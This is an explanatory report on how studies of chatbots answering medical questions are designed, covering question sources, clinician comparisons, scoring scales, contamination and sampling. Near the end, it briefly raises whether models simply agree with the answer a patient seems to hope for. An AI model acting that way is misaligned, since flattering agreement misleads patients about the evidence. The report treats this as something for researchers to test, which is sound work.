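# How studies of large language models on medical questions are designed: question sources, comparisons with clinicians, and evaluation scales

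## The parts of a study that puts medical questions to a chatbot

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to typed questions. People use these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Medical researchers often test chatbots by gathering medical questions, typing them into one or more chatbots, saving the answers and having somebody score them. They want to know whether the answers are good enough for a particular use, such as helping a parent understand a child's diagnosis or a doctor weigh a treatment.

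Such studies multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to the bibliometric review *ChatGPT-related research in medical education* (2026), researchers at first often tested it on licensing and specialty examinations, and the literature later broadened. In *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) trace the growth to patients' reported interest in asking chatbots for medical advice. Many patients and physicians already looked up health information online. But developers had typically not designed the chatbots for medicine, regulation of their medical use was lacking, and the chatbots could confidently state false things.

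The ease of running these studies probably helped too. They need no patients, so they usually need no approval from an ethics board. A clinician with a browser, a list of questions and two colleagues can finish one in weeks.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) counted records on generative language models in PubMed, the main index of medical literature. They found 52 for the first quarter of 2023 and 2,346 for the second quarter of 2026, including reviews, commentaries and papers on uses of LLMs other than answering questions. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted only peer-reviewed clinical studies and found 4,609 published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 gave the model exam-style tasks and 1,857 used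 simulated scenarios. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

### One study from start to finish

Ünyılmaz (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy and communication quality of large language models*, tested how well five chatbots answer families' questions about Ewing sarcoma, a rare and aggressive bone cancer that mainly affects children, adolescents and young adults. Families often struggle to find reliable information about the disease. The study's design is ordinary, so it is a useful example of the parts of such a study.

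Such a study begins with a question set, which is all the questions the model is asked. Ünyılmaz wrote twelve, drawing on cancer guidelines and earlier research into what parents look for, and two specialists in orthopaedic oncology approved them. They include whether the disease is hereditary, when surgery is necessary and how families can give emotional support. All twelve are open-ended, so the chatbot answers in free text instead of choosing from multiple options. Another researcher might have used vignettes, which are short written patient cases that each end in a question. Ünyılmaz deliberately included only what a family would ask and left out the harder decisions that physicians face, so a high score doesn't show that a chatbot can plan chemotherapy.

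Researchers next choose which models to test. Ünyılmaz tested GPT-5.2 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4, all in their publicly available form. The version numbers matter because developers replace the model behind a product name every few months.

Each question went into a new chat, in English, without preliminary instructions or follow-up questions, between December 2025 and January 2026. New chats were used because a chatbot treats everything earlier in a conversation as context, so an answer about radiotherapy could otherwise depend on what it had just written about surgery. Ünyılmaz reports no repeat runs. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on a second try, so the sixty saved answers are one sample of what each model might have written.

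Two orthopaedic surgeons who specialise in bone tumours acted as raters, the people who score the answers. They worked under blinding, which here means that Ünyılmaz hid from them which model had written which answer. Each surgeon gave each answer a single score from 1 to 4:

- 1 for an incorrect or potentially misleading answer
- 2 for a partly correct answer that is incomplete or unclear
- 3 for a clinically correct answer with minor omissions
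- 4 for an accurate and comprehensive answer that fully agrees with guidelines

Where the two scores differed, the surgeons read the answer again and settled the matter by discussion.

Every such study also needs a reference standard, meaning what it treats as the correct answer. This may be an exam key, a guideline, a panel's decision or a rater's own opinion. The top rating on Ünyılmaz's scale refers to guidelines, but the paper describes no reference answers for the two surgeons to check against, so in practice the standard was their own knowledge of the guidelines.

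### Reading the result

ChatGPT had the highest mean score (3.17), followed by Claude (3.00), DeepSeek (2.87), Grok (2.17) and Gemini (2.08). Ünyılmaz concludes that chatbots can support the education of patients and families but should not replace a specialist. That conclusion is modest, but the scores for the individual questions make the ranking less certain.

Claude received a 3 on all twelve questions. ChatGPT received a 3 on ten and a 4 on the other two, which were about heredity and emotional support. Those two answers account for ChatGPT's whole lead over Claude, which Ünyılmaz reports as statistically significant (p = 0.046). DeepSeek's printed mean is 2.87, but its twelve printed scores average 3.25, which would put it first if those scores are right.

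Ünyılmaz's statistical analysis also has a problem. It used the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each question and checks whether the ranks differ more than expected by chance. The reported statistic is 59.2, but the maximum for five models and twelve questions is 48 (12 × (5 − 1)). The calculation must therefore have used more than twelve rows of scores, presumably because each surgeon's scores were entered separately. Different surgeons' scores for the same answer are not independent, so treating them as separate questions makes a difference between models look more certain than it is.

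The single score also combines qualities that don't always occur together, as Ünyılmaz acknowledges. Grok received a 2 on eleven questions but a 4 on emotional support, where the surgeons liked its warmth. DeepSeek got its only 2 on that same question, for an answer they found technically sound but detached. A set with six questions on coping and six on treatment could well have produced a different ranking. The scores also fail to reflect some of what a family would most need to know. In their written comments, the surgeons observed that none of the five models stressed the importance of planning the biopsy at a specialised sarcoma centre, yet three of the five scored a 3 for their answer on diagnosis.

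Inter-rater agreement is how closely raters' scores of the same answers match. Ünyılmaz planned to report Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of this, but gives no value. The paper instead reports a Mann–Whitney test, which found no significant difference between the two surgeons' scores. This test compares the general level of two sets of scores, so it would also find no significant difference between two raters who gave equal numbers of 2s, 3s and 4s but to entirely different answers.

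*ChatGPT-5 versus other mainstream large language models* (2026) used a design similar to Ewing's. It tested five models on thirty questions about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, asking each model every question once, in Chinese. Two retinal specialists rated the answers from 1 to 5. The main difference from the Ewing design is that they scored accuracy, logic, coherence, safety and accessibility separately, which distinguishes a kind but vague answer from an accurate but cold one when a single score could rate them the same.

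*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) is a more careful study. The investigators put 150 questions about respiratory illness to three models twice, in separate conversations, and collected 900 answers. They set a reference standard for each question before collecting any answers. They also removed formatting that might have revealed which product wrote an answer, and shuffled the order in which raters saw the answers. This design requires neither patients nor a large budget, though it gives the raters a lot to read.

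### Comparison and scoring

In this report, a comparative study compares a model's answers with clinicians' answers to the same questions, since most readers will have that comparison in mind. A study without clinicians' answers is non-comparative, even if it compares several models. Ünyılmaz calls the Ewing study "comparative", and it does compare five models, but it has no clinicians' answers, so it cannot show whether a family would have fared better or worse by asking a doctor.

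Titles and methods sections are a poor guide to whether a study compares models with clinicians. *Risk-centered benchmarking of large language models for AI-enabled counseling* (2026), on thyroid eye disease, describes its design as a "cross-sectional comparative design", but it compares five models only with each other. *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines* (2026) is subtitled "a comparative study". The researchers wrote seventy questions from three sets of guidelines on anaplastic thyroid cancer and assessed how closely five models kept to the guidelines. Both studies measure sensible things, but neither shows how a clinician would have done.

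The other main choice is how to score the answers. In a direct judgement, the rater gives a verdict, such as correct or incorrect, or safe or unsafe, without using a graded scale. A Likert scale has ordered points, usually 4 or 5, on which the rater scores one quality of the answer. Researchers use the term loosely, and Ünyılmaz applies it to a scale that covers several qualities at once. A standardised instrument is a published questionnaire or formula with fixed items and scoring, such as DISCERN, a 1998 questionnaire for judging written information about treatment choices. Some researchers instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails to meet. Some use an LLM grader, a language model that scores another model's answers.

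### The reviews of this literature

No one can read thousands of these papers, and most of what is known about their design comes from reviews. Besides Huo and colleagues, who examined studies of chatbots giving health advice, four matter most:

- Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, covered evaluations across medicine, leaving out dentistry and pharmacy.
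- Carl, Schramm and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model use in clinical oncology*, kept to cancer.
- Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, collected studies with human raters.
- Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, did the same for a later period, and looked at how raters judged whether answers were reliable.

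| Review | Published | Studies | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | September 2024 | 142 | January 2018 to 22 February 2024 |
| Carl and colleagues | October 2024 | 34 | 2021 to 19 March 2024 |
| Lee and colleagues | November 2024 | 142 | January to September 2023 |
| Huo and colleagues | February 2025 | 137 | Up to 27 October 2023 |
| Yang and colleagues | August 2026 | 71 | January 2016 to July 2025 |

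Two of the five reviews contain 142 studies each, by coincidence. Some papers appear in more than one review, so adding the totals would count them more than once. Four of the searches ended by March 2024, when researchers were mostly testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so those reviews describe the field's first year or so. Yang and colleagues' search ended later, but their set is small, partly because they excluded 105 papers that dealt mainly with selecting or optimising a model. They searched from 2016 onward and found no eligible studies from before 2023.

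Lee and colleagues reviewed 142 early studies. In 53, researchers gave the model exam questions and counted the correct answers. In 80, medical professionals assessed what the model wrote. Four studies did both. In the remaining five, researchers removed the answer options from exam questions and had professionals judge the model's free-text replies.

The most practical tool for identifying the parts of a single study is the 18-item list that Carl and colleagues drew up to extract data from their cancer studies.

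| Part of the study | Items |
|---|---|
| Source of the questions | (1) where they come from; (2) how many there are |
| Model | (3) which model; (4) standard version, or one with further training on specific data |
| Questioning | (5) topic; (6) whether the paper supplies the questions and answers; (7) any prompt engineering, meaning wording designed to improve the answers; (8) one run or several; (9) a new chat for each question; (10) standalone questions or one continuing conversation; (11) language |
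| Scoring | (12) who the raters are and how experienced; (13) blinding; (14) number of raters; (15) inter-rater agreement; (16) what the study measures, such as accuracy or readability; (17) grading method; (18) control group |

The Ewing paper gives information for nearly all of these items, but not for repeat runs or an agreement statistic. The list has no item for the reference standard, so a paper could satisfy all 18 items without explaining what made an answer correct. It also has no item for the date of questioning, which helps identify the model version when a developer keeps updating the model.

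The control group in item 18 can also be another model, as in the example Carl and colleagues give, which compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Tam and colleagues likewise use "comparative analysis" for comparisons with human answers, other models or guidelines. Yang and colleagues class 38 of their 71 studies as comparative, but readers can't tell from that label alone how many of the 38 included a clinician's answer.

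## Where the questions come from

How researchers put together a set of questions affects whether a model's score on it will also hold for the questions that patients or doctors really ask. Huo and colleagues recorded the question sources in the 137 studies of health advice they reviewed. The counts for each source add up to more than 137 because some researchers combined sources.

| Source of the questions | Studies |
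|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 43 |
| No source stated | 37 |
| Websites of professional societies | 28 |
| Clinical practice guidelines | 24 |
| Other websites, not evidence-based | 12 |
| Patients' questions on websites and forums | 12 |
| Patients' questions on social media | 8 |
| Textbooks | 4 |

Three studies appear in both rows of patients' questions, so researchers used questions that patients had posted themselves in 17 of the 137 studies, or about one in eight. In more than twice as many studies, they gave no source for their questions.

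The cancer studies that Carl and colleagues reviewed used a different mix of question sources. Eight of the 34 used frequently asked questions from hospital websites, social media, search data and similar places, and another eight used clinical cases. Seven used guidelines, three used official information forums, two used exam banks and four gave no specific source. The remaining two were about simplifying or summarising text.

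*Large language models versus healthcare professionals in providing medical information* (Jacobs, Oosterhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies. Ten used FAQs from patient websites, six used questions that physicians had composed, and one combined the two. Only three used questions that patients had sent through an eHealth platform, an online service for contacting health professionals, although the review describes the 20 studies as involving real-world patient interactions.

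Estimates of how often researchers use real patients' data vary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found such data in 45 of 187 studies. Another 94 used virtual patients or questions without a case, and 48 gave too little detail to tell. *MedHELM* (2025), which presents a set of medical tests for LLMs, reports that only about 5% of medical evaluations use real health records. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues found data from real patients in 23% of the clinical studies they counted. These figures cover different collections of papers and count different things. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, for instance, included test results and images as well as clinical notes.

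### Exams, guidelines and expert consensus

Exam questions are the easiest to get because researchers can download a ready-made bank and use the exam key as the reference standard. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in language models, draws on several of these banks. MedQA has 1,273 test questions based on the US licensing exam, each of which describes one patient and asks about diagnosis or management. MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams for specialist training, tests single facts. The two can therefore give different impressions of the same model, although papers often describe both simply as medical exams.

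Exam questions test what examiners think a trainee should know. The writer of an exam case knows the answer and includes the facts needed to reach it. Patients don't know which facts matter, so they leave some out and add irrelevant details. A high exam score is evidence of medical knowledge, but it is weak evidence that a model would notice a missing fact and ask for it.

Guidelines also provide a reference standard. A researcher can turn a recommendation, such as offering a certain drug to patients with a certain condition, into a question about what those patients should receive. In *The doctors of the future*, a test of three models on male sexual and reproductive health, researchers wrote 70 questions this way from the 2024 guidelines of the European Association of Urology. They used only strong recommendations with good evidence behind them and made each question clear and fully specified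 because, they said, they wanted to test factual accuracy and not decisions under uncertainty. That is a reasonable aim, but the score then covers only the settled part of the subject, and doctors are more likely to want help with the rest.

Expert consensus can supply questions where good trials are lacking. In a Delphi study, experts vote on statements over several rounds, with feedback on the group's views between rounds. Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) took the questions for *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* from a 2025 Delphi consensus on bone stress injuries, a form of overuse damage common in runners. They hand-picked ten to cover the main clinical topics, all from parts where roughly 80% or more of the experts agreed. Five specialists then scored five chatbots' answers for accuracy and six other qualities.

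Gandini and colleagues chose nine further questions, three each from statements on which the experts had reached no consensus, partial consensus and unanimous agreement. One disputed question, with 50% agreement, was whether a runner may ever feel pain while running during rehabilitation. Each chatbot answered the nine questions three times, and reviewers checked whether its answers stayed the same but did not score them for correctness. The design therefore can't show whether a chatbot tells the user when experts disagree.

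The wording of guideline and consensus questions is biased towards doctors, because it uses medical terms and often includes the details that determine the answer, such as the stage of a tumour. A patient who doesn't yet know that the stage matters wouldn't type such a question, though a doctor might well.

### Questions from patients, or on their behalf

Many researchers write the patients' questions themselves. A specialist lists what patients usually ask, and a colleague or two may review the list, as in the Ewing sarcoma study. This method is quick and keeps the questions relevant, but it relies on what doctors remember patients asking. It can easily miss questions that patients are embarrassed to raise in a consultation or think of only at home, which may be the ones they take to a chatbot. Review by a second specialist doesn't help much, since that specialist sees patients in the same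 setting. The questions also come without a reference standard, so the researchers have to write one or rely on the raters' judgment. Selection bias is another risk, because an investigator who has used chatbots for months has a fair idea of which questions they get wrong.

Some researchers copy questions from the FAQ pages that medical societies and hospitals write for patients, and the page's own answers can serve as the reference standard. A 2023 study by Coskun and colleagues, included in Carl and colleagues' review, took 59 questions on prostate cancer from the European Association of Urology's patient information and compared ChatGPT's answers with the originals. These questions may not represent what patients ask, because the label "frequently asked" is seldom based on a count and societies tend to choose questions that have a clear general answer.

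The criteria for picking FAQs can narrow the set further. Beyatlı, Güngör and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of ChatGPT-4 Responses to Upper Tract Urothelial Carcinoma Questions*, collected 17 FAQs about a rare cancer of the upper urinary tract. They required each question to be common in practice according to experts, clearly phrased for lay readers, directly relevant to diagnosis, treatment or prognosis, and representative of typical concerns. These requirements are sensible, but they exclude patients' unusual or poorly worded questions.

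#### Search data

Search data offer some evidence of what the public wants to know. Google Trends shows the relative popularity of search terms and lists related queries. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, used it to find questions about primary aldosteronism, a hormonal cause of high blood pressure. They collected 34 candidate items from five years of worldwide queries related to "hyperaldosteronism". Two raters removed 3 unrelated items and 14 duplicates or near-duplicates, and rewrote the remaining 17 as complete, clear English questions from a patient's perspective.

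Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Google Trends gives no exact search counts and no information about who searched, so some of the searches attributed to patients may have come from students or nurses. The search term also covers more than the disease, since hyperaldosteronism can have other causes. The raters wrote the questions given to the chatbots in their own words, although a record links each question to the original search term.

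Only 2 of the 17 questions were explicitly about treatment, which affected the result. One of the scoring tools was DISCERN, a questionnaire for written information about treatment choices, so an answer that doesn't discuss treatment loses points on it even if the question wasn't about treatment. Over all 17 questions, Copilot had the highest median score and ChatGPT the lowest. On the two treatment questions, all four chatbots scored higher and their order changed.

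| Chatbot | Median DISCERN score, all 17 questions | Median DISCERN score, 2 treatment questions |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 43 | 48.5 |
| Perplexity | 42 | 53 |
| Gemini | 36 | 51 |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 49 |

Two questions are too few to show which chatbot is better on treatment, and Chen and colleagues ran no significance test on them. But the table shows how strongly a ranking can depend on the mix of questions. The mix in this study resulted from the search data and the removal of duplicates, not from a deliberate choice.

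Other studies filter search data more heavily. *Quality of Chatbot Responses to the Most Popular Questions Regarding Erectile Dysfunction* used data from September 2023 and excluded single words without a question pattern and anything not in English. This makes the list usable but leaves out people who search with a single word.

#### Forums and social media

Forums and social media contain questions in patients' own words, often including their worries and personal history. Some also contain clinicians' replies, which is why Ayers and colleagues could use one for their 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with physicians. The people who post are comfortable writing in public, and many may have had an unsatisfactory answer elsewhere, so they are not a cross-section of patients.

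Researchers also tend to tidy this material until it resembles an FAQ page. *Accuracy of AI chatbots in answering frequently asked questions on cervical cancer* used 74 questions from social media and community platforms, after excluding advertising, repeats, questions without proper grammar, and questions about personal health. Two gynaecologists then checked an answer key based on guidelines. It is much easier to write a key for a question like "What causes cervical cancer?" than for one from a woman who describes her own test result and asks whether to worry. Excluding personal questions made the test cleaner, but it also removed most of the reason for collecting questions from social media.

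Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 24 studies of patient information and found that some researchers had deliberately rephrased the questions to a set reading level, such as the US eighth grade. This makes the language of the questions comparably difficult, but it also removes differences in how patients write, since some write far below that level and others far above it.

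#### Messages to clinics

Messages that patients send to a clinic or an eHealth platform avoid several of these problems. The sender is a patient with a real reason to ask, and a professional has usually written a reply that can be compared with the model's. That reply may be wrong, since a busy clinician may have written it in a minute. The messages also represent only people who have access to a clinic and use its online service. Privacy is the main obstacle. Researchers need permission and have to remove identifying details, which is presumably why only three of Jacobs and colleagues' 20 studies used such messages. The chatbot did better in two of these studies and the professionals did better in one, but three studies are too few to show whether real messages are harder for a model than FAQs. Researchers without access to messages can instead ask patients in the waiting room what they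 would type into a chatbot.

### Cases and queries from clinical work

Vignettes test whether a model can apply knowledge to a patient. Researchers either invent the case or condense a real record, and they usually ask a panel to set the reference standard. Local clinicians can contribute cases that reflect their region's diseases and resources, as in a study of vignettes from Kenya. Whoever condenses a record decides what is relevant, which is a large part of the diagnostic work, so the model receives a partly solved problem.

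Cancer researchers often use cases from tumour boards, meetings at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a patient's treatment. The board's decision becomes the reference standard. These case sets are small. Of the eight case-based studies in Carl and colleagues' review, four had 10 cases, two had 20, one had 30 and one had 56.

Small studies of the same model can reach very different results. In 2023, Sorin and colleagues and Lukac and colleagues each gave GPT-3.5 ten breast cancer cases and compared its advice with a tumour board's decisions. Sorin and colleagues found agreement in 7 of 10 cases, while Lukac and colleagues found that 16% of the model's recommendations matched. The choice of cases may explain part of the gap, but the two teams also worded their questions and scored agreement differently.

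A board's decision is also not the only defensible one. It depends on the hospital's equipment, the trials open at the time and the patient's wishes, which the case summary may not mention. A model that disagrees with the board may be wrong, or may be following a guideline that the board had good reason to set aside.

Point-of-care queries are the questions that doctors and nurses type while they are working. Researchers can collect them from the logs of a reference tool or chatbot, and Real-POCQi is one such set. The queries represent only clinicians who already use these tools. They tend to be short and full of abbreviations, and they leave out much of the context the clinician knows. They come without a reference standard, and sometimes even a specialist can't tell what the person wanted to know. If researchers keep only the queries that make sense on their own, the set becomes tidier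 than what clinicians actually type.

### Questions written by a chatbot

Some researchers use chatbots to generate the questions. For *Performance of large language models in reporting oral health concerns*, Rast, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) looked for a published list of the most common questions about oral health and oral side effects in head and neck cancer, but found none. Two of them therefore each asked ChatGPT and Gemini, in German, for the ten most frequently asked questions on the subject, which gave them 40 questions in total. The researchers put all 40 to eight models, including the two that had generated them. No patients or laypeople helped prepare the questions.

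A chatbot's list of patient questions resembles the lists in its training data and isn't based on a count of what patients ask. The result is close to an average FAQ page, but without a society's name on it. Rast and colleagues also kept all 40 questions, although many overlapped. Eight were about dental and oral hygiene, but only one was about osteoradionecrosis, the death of jawbone after radiotherapy, which is among the most serious complications. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, removed 14 of their 34 items as duplicates or near-duplicates.

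The results show no clear sign that models do better on questions they wrote themselves. ChatGPT had the lowest median DISCERN score of the eight models, and Gemini's equalled the overall median. However, DISCERN doesn't measure correctness, and all eight models had a median of 5 out of 5 on the misinformation scale. They may all be reliable on this subject, but it is equally possible that a list of typical questions is too easy to reveal differences between them. Larger studies also use artificial material. *MedHELM* classes the 5,000 health conversations in the benchmark HealthBench as synthetic.

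### Answers that the model has already read

Developers train models on large amounts of public text. If a question and its answer are in that text, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out, and its score will then overstate how well it would do on new questions. Researchers call this contamination.

Overlap between test questions and training text, known as contamination, is common in general-purpose tests. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that searches very large text collections for exact sequences of words, and reports that many widely used tests overlapped heavily with text of the kind used for training. It also reports that a clean test can become contaminated. The 2024 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition, were absent from two older collections, but 10% of them appeared in a web crawl from January 2025. A medical question set published with its answers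 can spread in the same way.

Developers can delete exact copies of test questions from the training data, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because paraphrases, partial solutions and discussions of the same questions remain. This applies strongly to medical exam questions, which students often discuss and rewrite for one another.

Researchers outside the companies that build the models usually can't inspect the training data, so they look for indirect signs that a model has already seen the questions. *PersianMedQA* (2025), a set of questions from Iranian residency exams, used two common checks. The researchers searched the web for the exact wording of a sample of fewer than 50 questions and found almost none. They also compared accuracy by exam year, from 2011 to 2024, because a model that had memorised old exams should do worse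 on new ones. Accuracy did not drop for the 2023 and 2024 exams, which were newer than most of the models' training data.

Neither check is conclusive. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases, translations, and pages that are no longer online. The comparison by year is valid only if the exams were equally hard, but accuracy fell for 2020 and 2021, which the researchers attribute to harder exams during the pandemic. If they are right, an easier exam could also hide a drop in accuracy.

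*From Small to Large* withholds the answer options in one experiment to see how much a model's accuracy depends on them. Another experiment involves reconstructing the questions to look for signs that a model is already familiar with the test. Such experiments reveal more about how a model reached its score than a web search does, though a model can also lose accuracy without the options because the question is harder.

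Chatbots that search the web can also come across a test while taking it, even if the questions are newer than the chatbots' training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines this problem with 6,803 questions, most from medical tests. One set, MedBullets, consists of practice questions that its makers posted on Twitter between April 2022 and December 2023.

Question sources differ considerably in how likely they are to be in a model's training data. FAQ pages carry the highest risk because they print each question beside its answer, often on one of the most visited sites on the subject. Private messages and unpublished vignettes carry the lowest. If patients will ask a chatbot exactly what is on the FAQ page, it is useful for the model to have been trained on that page, and a high score is a fair measure of how well it will answer them. The score is misleading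 when researchers take it as evidence that the model can handle a question that nobody has answered online.

### How source and wording change the score

Several studies have asked the same model both frequently asked questions (FAQs) and questions based on guidelines, and the models have tended to do worse on the guideline questions. In a 2024 study reviewed by Carl and colleagues, Ozgor and colleagues put 210 questions about urological cancers to GPT-4. Raters gave significantly lower quality scores to its answers to guideline questions than to its answers to FAQs. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a systematic review, gives kidney cancer figures that appear to come from this study, with mean scores of 4.5 out of 5 for 47 FAQs and 3.7 for 37 guideline questions. The same review includes a study of kidney stones in which ChatGPT answered 94.6%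 of 93 FAQs completely correctly, compared with 83.3% of 60 guideline questions.

Beyatlı and colleagues designed their study around this comparison. Besides the 17 FAQs, they took 60 questions from the 2025 European guideline on the same cancer, and two urologists scored the answers without knowing which group a question belonged to. ChatGPT-4 answered all 17 FAQs and 54 of the 60 guideline questions (90%) correctly. The difference in accuracy scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). With so few FAQs, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so its result is consistent with the earlier ones but adds little to them.

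Guideline questions may be harder than FAQs because they ask for more specific facts, such as the interval between two scans, whereas an FAQ like "What are the symptoms?" has many acceptable answers. FAQs are also more likely to be in the training data. These comparisons don't show whether these are the reasons, but choosing FAQs makes a chatbot look better whether or not the researcher intends it.

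To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to keep the medical facts the same and change how the patient tells them. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh (2026) retold each of 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices, one clinical and two marked by the patient's socioeconomic or cultural background, and checked that the retellings kept the original facts. Singh then tested twelve openly available models, and all of them were less accurate when the patient spoke in a marked voice. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0), which amounts to 26% more errors.

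The length of the retellings and the clinical content added to them did not explain the drop. It persisted even when the retelling contained the original vignette word for word, which suggests that the surrounding story distracted the models. Singh is cautious about the cause because the settings used to generate the text differed between the voices. The models also had only 3 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the drop may differ in the much larger models behind leading chatbots.

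Singh also tried a remedy in which the model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical vignette and then answered from its own rewrite. This halved the gap and raised accuracy in the marked voices by 3.9 points, but the rewrites sometimes contained plausible details that the patient had never mentioned. Researchers who turn a patient's message into a clean question run the same risk, and they also do part of the model's work for it.

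Even a small change in phrasing might change a model's answer. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ask about the same clinical trial in positive and negative terms, and in technical and plain language. Since the evidence doesn't change, a reliable model should reach the same conclusion each time. Question sets made up of neutral FAQs can't show whether a model agrees with whatever the patient seems to hope, because the questions don't suggest a preferred answer.

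### How many questions, and which ones

Most question sets are small. Carl and colleagues found a median of 51 questions and a range of 8 to 293. Lee and colleagues found that among studies in which medical professionals scored the answers, 54 (64% of those that stated a number) had 50 questions or fewer. Exam-based studies used more questions, and 11 of 62 had more than 500. Most sets are small because open-ended answers take a lot of work to score. A computer can check thousands of multiple-choice answers against a key, but 50 open-ended questions put to five chatbots and scored by two raters require 500 readings.

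A small question set gives an imprecise result. ChatGPT-4's score of 90% on 60 guideline questions in Beyatlı and colleagues' study has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. Results for subgroups are much less precise. The same paper reports that the model answered only 25% of the questions on follow-up correctly, calls this the most notable finding, and warns about follow-up advice. But the model made only six errors in total, spread over three categories, so the follow-up category can't have had more than four questions, and the warnings are based on three wrong answers.

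Researchers can estimate in advance how many questions they need to detect a difference of a given size. Huo and colleagues found such a calculation in only 3 of 137 studies.

Adding questions makes the result more precise but doesn't correct a poor choice of questions. For that, researchers need a defined pool, such as all messages that a clinic received in one year, and a random draw from it. Suppose that a clinic received 1,000 messages: 600 about lifestyle, 300 about medicines and 100 about new symptoms. A chatbot would answer 95% of the first group correctly, 90% of the second and 60% of the third. Its accuracy on the whole pool is then:

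0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 90%

A random draw of 100 messages will probably give a result near 90%, and the researchers can calculate its likely error. If they instead hand-pick the same number from each group, they will get about 82%. If they mostly pick lifestyle questions, because these are easy to score, they will get nearly 95%. Each figure is correct for the questions asked, but only the random draw supports a conclusion about the clinic's messages as a whole. A hand-picked list usually has no larger pool to compare it with, so nobody can work out how unrepresentative it is. Readers also can't rule out that the researchers chose, perhaps unintentionally, questions they expected the chatbot to get right or wrong.

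A simple random sample of 100 messages would include only about ten on new symptoms, too few to judge the answers reliably where a wrong one could do the most harm. Researchers can instead draw a fixed number at random from each group, say 50, to get a usable figure for each. They can then weight the results by the groups' real shares, as in the calculation above, to get a fair figure for the whole.

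Hand-picking questions is still reasonable for some purposes. Gandini and colleagues wanted questions at three levels of expert agreement, and a random draw might have missed one of them. It also makes sense for researchers looking for dangerous failures to choose questions where a wrong answer could cause harm. Hand-picked questions can show that a failure occurs, but not how often patients would encounter it.

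Even a large random sample of questions represents only the pool it came from. Questions drawn from a guideline cover only what the guideline covers, and questions drawn from a clinic's messages leave out people who never write to a clinic. Researchers can at least make their selection transparent by finalizing the list before they see any answers and by publishing both the questions they used and the candidates they dropped. In Huo and colleagues' review, 93 of the 137 studies included the full text of the questions.

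## Putting the questions to the model and reporting how it was done

Once the question set is final, researchers send the questions to the model and save the answers. The text they send, called a prompt, may be the bare question or the question with added instructions. Sending prompts involves several choices that can change the answers, and many papers don't report those choices.

### Which system answers

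Researchers can use the product, meaning the website or app that the public uses, or connect their own software to the model through the developer's application programming interface (API). The product may add hidden instructions to the question, search the web, filter the answer or route the question to one of several models, and outsiders can't inspect these steps. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, tested five chatbots on their public websites and acknowledged that they couldn't check any of these steps. An API removes some of these layers and lets researchers choose a model by its exact name. It is better for testing a model, while the product is closer to what a patient would get.

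The exact model name matters because one product name can cover several models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, asked about visual field defects, which are gaps in vision that brain diseases can cause. They used APIs and listed an identifier for each model, such as "gpt-5.6-sol", but couldn't verify the exact build of any of them. Gemini had the lowest accuracy scores, but they tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, so the result may not apply to Google's larger ones.

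Settings also affect the answers. A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one, so a higher temperature makes the answers vary more. Other settings limit the length of the answer or control how much the model reasons before answering. Li and colleagues did not change the temperature but set reasoning to the highest level available for each model. A patient using a free product might get less reasoning, and perhaps a worse answer.

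The date helps identify the model version, and a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages a month later. The place can matter too, since developers don't offer the same features in every country. A comparison is fairest when all the models receive the questions at about the same time. Li and colleagues collected all 150 answers between 9:00 and 18:00 on 15 August 2026.

### What the model reads besides the question

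Ünyılmaz opened a new chat for each question, but not all researchers do. In 2023, Holmes and colleagues gave exam questions to a model in batches of 20, and Carl and colleagues point out that the extra context may have improved its performance. Schulte, whose study is also in Carl and colleagues' review, deliberately used one continuing conversation to reduce variation between answers. Some products can carry information from earlier conversations into a new chat, so researchers who open new chats also need to switch off memory and personalisation.

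Most researchers send a single question and save the first answer. Real patients can reply, and a chatbot may need more information to answer well. If its response is a question about a tumour's stage and the study allows no reply, raters have to score a request for information as if it were advice. Researchers who allow follow-ups need fixed rules for them, or they may give one model more help than another.

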